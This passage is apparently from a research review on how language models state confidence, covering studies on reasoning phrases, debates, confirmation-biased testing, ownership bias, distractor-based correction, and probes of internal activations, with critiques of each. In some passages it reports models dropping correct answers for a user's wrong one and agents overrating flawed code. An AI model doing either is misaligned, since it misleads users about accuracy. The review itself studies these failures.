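Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied how the wording of a model's reasoning relates to its confidence. Seven models worked through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the end of each piece of reasoning and computed the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They then fitted a regression that predicted this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared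 in the reasoning.

In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the words "looking", "yes", "option" and "answer" were associated with higher confidence, and "consider", "perhaps", "subtract" and "stuck" with lower confidence. Surprisingly, the phrase "option perhaps answer" was associated with higher confidence even though it contains "perhaps". Phrases associated with low confidence included "pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream". The researchers had pooled five sets of questions, one of them mathematical, and these phrases suggest that the regression partly picked up the subject of the question.

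To test whether the five phrases most associated with high confidence help cause it, the researchers told each model either to use them or to avoid them. One version of the instruction to avoid them included a warning that such phrases lead to overconfidence, and another did not. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in each case.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid, with warning | Avoid, no warning | Use |
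|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

Avoiding the phrases, with the warning, lowered the ECE in six of the seven models. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases affect confidence and that using them made models more overconfident. The last column doesn't support the second claim, since the ECE fell in five models when they used the phrases. For Nemotron, most of the benefit of avoiding the phrases vanished without the warning, so the warning itself probably produced most of that benefit.

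Accuracy also changed, so the ECE is a poor measure of how confidence changed. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases with the warning, and Phi-4 mini's fell from 66% to 25% when it used them. The researchers report a failure on Llama 3.3 70B, where avoiding the phrases raised the ECE from 0.121 to 0.146 and lowered accuracy from 38% to 28%.

In the same study, when models reasoned, the length of their reasoning had no consistent effect on their confidence. The estimates for different models clustered near zero, some positive and some negative. This doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, who compared reasoning with none, but it is some evidence against the idea that confidence builds up sentence by sentence.

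### Debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, a model has to write reasons for one side and read reasons for the other. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The researchers then repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves.

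| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, with bets made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. Yet in 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for a single debate, because neither model had seen its opponent's latest speech when it stated its confidence. Two card players who each hold a good hand can both reasonably expect to win. Over many debates, though, the average debater wins half the time, so an average confidence of 83% is far too high, whoever the judges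 are.

The rise in confidence is a separate fault. Each model argued the same assigned side throughout, so the claim "I will win" stayed fixed, and a fair reasoner's confidence in it should not have drifted on average. When a model placed its three bets, it could see one, two and then three of its own speeches, and none, one and then two of its opponent's, so it always saw one more of its own. If all speeches are equally strong, the balance-of-evidence rule predicts no change in confidence, while the chosen-evidence rule predicts the rise that occurred.

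That is suggestive, but nobody varied the strength of either side's case. A model might have believed that its rebuttals had defeated the other side, or it might simply raise its bet every round. The models also had not chosen the side they were rating, so this is at best related to positive evidence bias. The pattern has exceptions too. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 65.4% against other models and ended at 64.0%, and o3-mini, when told that its chance was 50%, bet 50 at the start and the end.

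### Asking for reasons against the answer

Prasad and Nguyen also told models debating their own copies to think about why they would win and, explicitly, why their opponent could. Confidence then rose from 67.0% to 70.1% over the debate, compared with 64.1% to 75.2% without this instruction. The prompt reduced the rise but did not lower opening confidence, and final confidence was still 20 points above the 50% chance of beating an identical copy.

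In the 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing a reason against their answer also helped people, but writing one reason for it and one against, which is closer to the debate prompt, did not reliably help. The contrary reasons may also not be what helped the models, since merely telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was really another copy of the same model, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

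Mei and colleagues ran a stricter test, using questions with known answers. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh instance of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Asking the fresh instance simply to think the reasoning over made average calibration slightly worse. Asking it to find flaws improved average calibration, especially on SimpleQA. With that request, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave nearly twice as many confidence ratings between 90% and 95% after reviewing its own reasoning.

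The neutral request is a useful control because it suggests that a second look is not enough by itself. The corresponding control in the human experiment was a group that wrote only supporting reasons, and none of these model studies includes such a group.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) applied the idea to coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. Agents reviewing finished work tended to note what looked good and seldom tried to break it. One gave 85% confidence to a small, plausible-looking fix. Telling agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. Looking for bugs also took about twice as many steps and raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

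An overconfident agent could achieve this by lowering its confidence equally on good and faulty work, which would leave the AUROC unchanged. For the GPT model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.55, so looking for bugs seems mostly to have lowered the agent's confidence whether or not the work was faulty. For Claude, it rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which means the agent had learned something about which work was faulty.

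### Tests that fit the guess

A model that can run tests can also gather support for its answer through the tests it chooses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied which tests models choose, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the player guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit.

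Suppose the hidden rule is "increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers". Testing 4, 6, 8 gets a "yes" under both rules, so it can't distinguish them. Testing 1, 3, 5 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess. A player who kept choosing tests like the first and counted every "yes" as support would become more confident in a wrong rule. It is unknown whether models do become more confident, because the experiment measured how they searched for the rule, and nobody asked them how confident they were.

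The study covered eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran with and without a thinking mode, in which they reason in writing before responding. Each played 80 games. Without special instructions, between 58% and 88% of a model's tests fitted its current guess, and models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models that ran more tests that did not fit their guesses found the rule more often.

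That correlation doesn't prove that confirming tests caused the failures. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though it made the model's tests more one-sided. A test that fits the guess can still refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no".

The researchers tried two remedies that had worked on people. For Think-in-Opposites, they told the player to pick a property of the last three numbers and test a set with the opposite property. For Dual-Goal, they asked the player to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't, so that a set that gets a "no" is an example of the second rule instead of a failure. The paper's headline rise in success, from 42% to 56%, matches the results for its six thinking models alone. They averaged 42% without help, 55%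 with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. The other five models averaged 19%, 25% and 13%, so they did worse with Dual-Goal than without help.

Training can help a model keep the better testing habit without being prompted. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and it then solved 64% of number games without the prompt, up from 41%. It also improved from 57% to 77% at a game it had not trained on, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, improved from 21% to 35% at the number game but only from 32% to 34% at the new one.

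## Experiments on a model's own answer and its rivals

A model can become more confident in an answer without any new evidence, just because the conversation presents the answer as the model's own. Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as coming from the user or from the assistant, the role the model plays. Researchers can write any text into the assistant's turn, including an answer the model never gave.

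### The same answer from two speakers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used this method to measure ownership bias in six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers took four-option questions from MMLU and put one option either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. The last column gives the result for GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model.

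| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points |
| Verbal label | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points |

The models varied widely around the averages. Presenting the answer as the model's own raised the percentage by 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

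The researchers tested all four options of every question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers that appeared as its own. The bias therefore depends on who seems to have written the answer, and the model need not have chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, used answers that the models had actually given when they compared shown and hidden answers.

False labels may exaggerate the problem. With the chat format, the six models answered 73% of the questions correctly on average. A model that treats the label as true has some reason to start near 73% for its own answer and near 25% for an option that a user might have picked at random. Average confidence, depending on the measure, was between 50% and 79% for the model's supposed answers and between 34% and 61% for the user's. But the bias also appeared when models judged answers they had generated to questions without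 listed options. On an open-ended version of MMLU, models were 7.5 to 19.6 points more confident in their own answers than in the same answers presented as a user's, and the ECE was 6.3 to 18.1 points higher for their own.

The study recommends presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowers the ECE, but the MMLU figures don't show that it helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a quarter of the options were correct, and average confidence was above 25% in both conditions, so subtracting a few points from every rating would also have lowered the ECE. When confidence was expressed as percentages or labels, the ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did. The AUROC would be more informative. More encouragingly, models gave one group of wrong answers confidence close to zero when they were presented as the user's, and up to 60% when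 they were presented as the model's own.

The two prompts also differed in wording as well as speaker, since one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". Without a condition in which a third party supplies the answer, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a model favouring its own answers and how much from it doubting the user's.

Ownership is also not the main reason these models are overconfident. The same study measured token-probability confidence before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after this training, and to 0.22 with the chat format added.

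Work on error correction supports the idea that labels matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, in a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 60% of the time when the user's message repeated it. Repeating the claim as a calculator's output raised the rate by only 3 points, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Each setting had only 30 problems. Models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the experiment measures what models object to, which may differ from how confident they are. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025)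 had already found that models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the errors appear elsewhere.

Sycophancy would make a model more confident in the user's answer than in its own, which is the opposite of ownership bias. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which most instruction-tuned models trusted the user's statements over the assistant's. That result may be compatible with ownership bias, because choosing between two speakers who disagree is a different task from rating a single answer.

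### Answers that cannot all be right

If only one of several answers can be right, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. In the MMLU experiment, confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Because the totals exceeded 100% in both cases, ownership bias explains only part of the excess.

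Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use such totals to correct a model's confidence. The model answers a question and then produces several distractors, which are plausible alternative answers. In a separate prompt for each candidate, it rates how likely that candidate is to be right. The researchers suspect that when a model knows little about a subject, it leans toward accepting a claim simply because the claim is in the prompt. They call this suggestibility, and assume that it multiplies confidence in every answer to a given question by the same factor. If the uninflated confidences add up to 1, the reported ones add up to that factor, and dividing by the total removes it:

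corrected confidence = c₀ / (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_n),

where c₀ is the confidence in the model's answer and c₁ to c_n are the confidences in its rivals. If the total is below 1, the list has probably missed an answer the model finds plausible, so the method leaves c₀ as it is.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a confidence of 0.9 and two rival answers 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing each by their total, 2.0, gives corrected confidences of 0.45 for the model's answer and 0.30 and 0.25 for the rivals.

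In practice, a model's total confidence across competing answers can be much higher. One question in SimpleQA asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 2 with 100% confidence, but the right answer was 3. When the researchers asked about other numbers separately, it also gave 100% to 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 years, and 80% to 5 and 10. The correction cut its confidence in 2 years to 10%.

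The full method averages the corrected confidence with agreement among repeated samples. In the table below, the uncorrected figures are P(True). The first four models answered questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, and the last two answered questions from SimpleQA.

| Model | ECE: uncorrected → corrected → full method | AUROC: uncorrected → corrected → full method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 → 0.171 → 0.097 | 0.817 → 0.853 → 0.879 |
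| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 → 0.084 → 0.177 | 0.720 → 0.806 → 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 → 0.168 → 0.044 | 0.826 → 0.845 → 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 → 0.218 → 0.121 | 0.702 → 0.791 → 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 → 0.164 → 0.089 | 0.644 → 0.729 → 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 → 0.105 → 0.088 | 0.617 → 0.662 → 0.762 |

Dividing by the total improved both measures in all six models. The higher AUROC matters most because it shows that the correction did more than lower every confidence score. On SimpleQA, however, agreement among samples alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for both models, better than the corrected confidence. Much of the full method's success on these hard questions may come from the sampling. But for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, sampling alone gave worse calibration than the full method, even with 100 samples.

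The correction depends heavily on which rivals are listed. In the example with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, leaving out the last rival would give 0.60 instead of 0.45. Counting a paraphrase of the 0.6 rival as another answer would give 0.35. To limit this dependence, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small separate model to judge which candidates overlap or contradict each other, and give overlapping ones less weight. Without the weights, the corrected ECE for Qwen3 8B was 0.358, worse than with no correction.

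Even with the weights, the method can assign low confidence to a reasonable answer. One TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, and the listed answer is "A machine gun". Qwen3 8B answered "A gun" with full confidence, but it gave the same confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and the correction reduced the confidence in "A gun" to 17%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin consider it debatable whether "A gun" is specific enough to be correct.

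Another weakness is that the correction assumes every answer's confidence is inflated by the same factor. Suppose the uninflated confidences are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and some bias doubles only the first, to 0.90. The correction then gives 0.62, which is still too high. Ownership bias could cause such uneven inflation, but the researchers avoid it by presenting every answer as a "candidate answer" in a new prompt. A more familiar name or a more natural phrase might still get a larger boost than its rivals. The factor also can't be the same for every answer once ratings reach 100%. In the Mufti example, eight of the ten ratings were 100%, so dividing them can't show which of those eight answers the model thought most likely.

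### Asking for confidence without an answer

If the presence of an answer inflates confidence, removing the answer should lower confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* using Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. An estimate of seven counted as 70% confidence. The model answered the questions in a separate prompt.

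The researchers compared this with two other prompts. With the standard prompt, the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. With the quiz prompt, it answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The quiz prompt is the most useful comparison because the model also gives a count out of ten. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 SimpleQA questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
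|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 87% | 56 points |
| Quiz | 36% | 78% | 42 points |
| Answer-free | 36% | 25% | 6 points |

Asking for a count lowered confidence by 9 points, and leaving out the answers lowered it by another 53. Each prompt covered ten questions, so the whole test consists of ten estimates. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the drop is very large. On an easier set of questions, where GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, its estimate without the answers averaged 75%, so it had not simply switched to low numbers.

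On multiple-choice questions, the benefit was greatest where the models did worst. For expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 48.5 points with the standard prompt, 30.6 with the quiz and 16.1 when it estimated its score without answering. On easy questions, estimating without answering could worsen calibration. Llama 3 70B got 90% of college biology questions right, and its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points with this method.

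The method gives one estimate for ten questions, so it cannot show which of the ten answers to doubt. It also has the model judge how well it will do on a set of questions instead of whether a particular answer is right. The three models in Xu and colleagues' main experiments all date from 2024.

### Does stated confidence depend on the answer?

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that verbalized confidence is nearly independent of the model's answer. For each question they collected several different answers, up to 30 on TriviaQA and up to four on multiple-choice sets. They placed each answer before the confidence rating and computed the model's probability of giving each possible rating. They then compared these probabilities for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the values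 clustered near 0, though some pairs had much higher values.

The researchers treat two sets of ratings as similar when the divergence is 0.1 or less, which is a generous threshold. If a model rates one answer "high" 90% of the time and another "high" 55% of the time, and otherwise rates them "low", the divergence is only 0.08, although anyone relying on the ratings would care about the difference.

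In another test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding tokens, which have no meaning, and confidence stayed high. Padding rarely appears in the middle of a reply, so models' reaction to it may be a poor guide to their normal behaviour, but the result suggests that they can report high confidence even when there is no answer to assess.

The researchers then trained models to give different ratings to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, using one or two thousand questions. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 21.9 to 6.2 points and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77, with almost no change in accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions not used in training, the AUROC reached only 0.58. In the trained models they tested, confidence also fell when padding replaced the answer.

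Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The training results don't firmly support this, because an existing method, ConfTuner, produced a higher AUROC for Gemma on all three sets of questions. ConfTuner trains confidence to match correctness without contrasting two answers to the same question. Ignoring the answer also explains poor discrimination better than it explains high confidence, since a model that always reports its usual success rate is not overconfident.

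Other researchers disagree about how much the answer affects a model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the internal circuit behind high stated confidence responds to an answer largely regardless of whether it is correct, while *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found an internal signal that reflects how well the answer fits the question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, report that stated confidence depends on how a supplied answer is written, so it is sensitive to the answer, though not necessarily to whether the answer is true.

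### Neglected rivals, trust in the prompt or a habit of high numbers

The simplest explanation is that models have learned to give high numbers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) noted that models state confidence much as people do, and suggested that they are imitating people. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The padding result is also consistent with this explanation.

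However, a fixed habit cannot explain everything. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 78% to 25% when it estimated its score without answering the questions. Qwen3 8B reported certainty that a bomb could be in Carla's cello case but gave only a 1% chance that a pair of binoculars could be. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that overconfidence varied with the task.

The tendency may be strongest right after a model has answered. Seo and colleagues had models give the answer and the confidence rating in the same turn, and before training the AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.52 and 0.56. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for confidence as a percentage in a new prompt, which presented the answer as a "candidate answer", and the AUROC on the same benchmark was between 0.70 and 0.79. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but ownership bias would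 be expected to produce a difference in this direction.

Neglect of rivals is the explanation closest to positive evidence bias. Under the chosen-evidence rule, a model's confidence in competing answers can add up to more than 1 if it has strong evidence for each, but should be low for all of them if it has little evidence for any. GPT-4.1 can hardly have had strong evidence for eight different lengths of the Mufti's term, yet it was certain of each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that Qwen3 8B's totals tended to be higher on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. If wrong answers mostly reflect a lack of knowledge, this counts against the chosen-evidence rule and in favour of suggestibility. But a model can also get a question wrong because it has strong evidence for several answers, and then the rule would predict high totals too.

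If models overlook alternatives, having them list the alternatives should make their reported confidence more accurate. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared prompting for a single percentage with prompting for ten guesses and a probability for each. On TriviaQA, prompting for ten guesses improved ECE in two of the four small models, worsened it in the other two, and lowered AUROC in three. This is weak evidence against neglect of alternatives, since a model might list them and still give them too little weight.

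If models trust whatever the prompt contains, that explains the Mufti example well. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports a similar effect, from an exploratory analysis, in AI agents that had only limited means of checking facts. When the agents saw a wrong suggestion before answering, their average confidence rose from 45.5% to 69.2%, while their accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. Such trust would have to depend on who gave the answer, because models were less confident in an answer presented as the user's than in the same answer presented as their own.

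The comparison between the quiz and answer-free prompts is the best evidence against the idea that models report high confidence out of fixed habit. The Mufti example is the clearest case that can't be explained by neglect of rivals. None of these experiments changed the evidence for a rival while keeping the displayed answer and its author the same. Researchers could do this by giving a model a new fact that supports answer B, then asking about A and B in separate prompts, presenting each as a candidate answer with no author. If confidence in B rises but confidence in A does not change, the model is neglecting the rival when it judges A. If neither changes, the model has either ignored the fact or reported a number out of habit, and asking it to choose between A and B would show which.

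## Comparisons of stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations

A model's stated confidence can predict its errors poorly even when its internal activations predict them better. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer scored 0.701, and a classifier that used its activations scored up to 0.837. A positive evidence bias could also differ between these measures.

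Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute at each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from activations, such as whether an answer is right. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Steering means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs, such as the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence trials. If the model's stated confidence changes, the pattern can influence it. In activation patching, researchers damage part of the input, restore the original activations in one place, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. This shows whether the activations in that place are enough to restore the behaviour.

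### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right and whether the model will later stand by it. The model first answered a question. In a second prompt, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either on a ten-label scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In another prompt, it saw the same question and answer and had to choose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The first two prompts did not mention this choice.

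Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered up to 2,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA and 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They did not write out any reasoning. Kumaran took token-probability confidence from the first answer and corrected it with temperature scaling, as in the advice experiments.

The main measure is the gap

AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

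The first term is the probability that a randomly picked answer the model later gives to the user has higher confidence than a randomly picked answer it withholds. The second is the usual AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. If the first is 0.75 and the second is 0.59, the gap is +0.16.

That was the average gap for verbalized confidence across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt wording and rating format, including the reasoning models described below. For token probabilities, the average was not reliably different from zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning, it was +0.015.

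Token probabilities predicted abstention only about as well as they predicted correctness. In these four models, the AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and from 0.50 to 0.68 for verbalized confidence. Kumaran stresses that verbalized confidence still contains some information about correctness.

The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for the labelled ratings stayed above 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

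Verbalized confidence can predict correctness much better in other settings. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for an answer and a confidence rating together on 100 TriviaQA questions. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, well above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors, but they are evidence against treating stated confidence as uninformative in general.

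### Removing what the two measures share

Verbalized confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contains only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model makes an imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, reports it, and abstains whenever it is below 60%. The reported number would predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness less well because the estimate is imperfect.

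Kumaran therefore used a linear regression to predict verbalized confidence from token-probability confidence and examined the residuals, which are the actual ratings minus the predicted ones. If the regression predicts 80% for two answers and the model reports 90% for one and 65% for the other, the residuals are +10 and −15 points.

The residuals for the labelled ratings still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over the eight combinations, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran also did the reverse and removed from token probabilities whatever the labelled ratings could predict. Those residuals predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer as well as some information about whether that answer is right.

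The argument is that if verbalized confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, its residuals would be noise and would predict neither outcome. This is true only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. In the example with the 60% cut-off, a model might overestimate its chance of being right whenever a question mentions a familiar name, and so report more confidence and abstain less often. The overestimate would remain in the residuals and predict abstention, even if it were unrelated to correctness. The residuals could therefore reflect a readiness to commit, or a persistent mistake about how likely the answer is to be right.

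The similarity of the confidence and abstention prompts could also explain part of the gap. Both show the model "Your previous answer", while the token probabilities come from a prompt that does not. Choice-supportive bias could therefore affect both the stated confidence and the decision whether to abstain without affecting the token probabilities. Measuring P(True) in a prompt that shows the answer would help separate the effect of showing it from the effect of asking for a rating.

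### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment on four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B in thinking mode. The new test added two harder question sets to the original ones, including the free-response questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

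Token probabilities are a poorer reference in these models because, once the reasoning is finished, one option usually has nearly all the probability. To reduce this problem on two of the question sets, Kumaran cut off the reasoning after 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer and measured the probabilities at that point. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations, and in four of them verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.70 for verbalized confidence and 0.54 for token probabilities.

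The residual analysis is correspondingly less informative. After Kumaran removed what correctness and token probabilities could predict, verbalized confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But the reference was weak, so this adjustment could not have removed much. Both the confidence and abstention prompts also included the model's reasoning, so a persuasive argument could have both raised confidence and discouraged abstention.

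### The commitment signal inside Gemma

Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstention. One predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns, with a cosine similarity of −0.01, where 0 means that changing one pattern has no effect on the other. At the end of the question, before the model reached the options or the answer, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53.

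A difference in this direction is not surprising, because the model's own computation determines whether it abstains, while the correctness of its answer depends on facts it may never have learned. No probe can distinguish a false belief from a true one if both produce the same activations.

The steering results are stronger evidence that confidence and commitment are connected. Kumaran took the activation pattern associated with high verbalized confidence and removed the part it shared with the corresponding pattern for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 away from the remaining pattern made it abstain more often. Steering toward the pattern had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time. Steering with the pattern specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, consistent with an earlier experiment in *Causal Evidence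 that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The decision to abstain therefore does not depend only on whatever produces verbalized confidence.

Measures of confidence also diverge during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures after a user repeated a question, agreed with the answer or supplied a different one. In Qwen2.5 7B, verbalized confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed level or rose. The probability the model assigned to the wording of its answer often rose over the same turns. P(True) hardly changed, except that it collapsed when the model abandoned a right answer for a user's wrong one.

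Tran also trained a probe to recognise right answers at the first turn. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score later rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers the user had corrected, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. This result did not replicate on new questions in four of the other models. The fall in verbalized confidence was also mostly confined to Qwen2.5 7B, but GPT-4o lost confidence after blank advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Experimenters who present contrary evidence in a later turn therefore need a control turn with no evidence, or they may mistake this drift for a response to the evidence.

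### When the model assesses its answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether a model assesses its answer automatically or only when someone asks for a rating. In the main experiments, the prompt showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The model computes the activations at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a rating.

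Steering the model at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered its stated confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other trials, which lowered confidence to the bottom of the scale, and then restored the original activations in one place. Restoring the activations at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence.

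The researchers tested whether the activations at the line break stored only the answer or also an assessment of it. They copied these activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial with a different question. Confidence fell more than when the copied activations came from another high-confidence trial, so the activations contained information about confidence as well as about the answer.

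In a further test, the researchers blocked the final colon's direct access to the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked the connection from the line break to the final colon instead, about 21% of ratings changed. This larger effect appeared only with a short prompt, perhaps because the full instructions let the information reach the colon by other routes.

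The tests give good evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model stores an assessment when it answers and retrieves it later. The paper also concludes that the tests rule out an assessment made on request. This goes too far, because most ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked the connection from the line break. The tokens of the rating instructions could also draw on the question and answer and pass a new assessment to the colon.

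The stored assessment contains information beyond what token probabilities provide. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Steering or patching just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token, did not affect stated confidence. The results were broadly similar in Qwen2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

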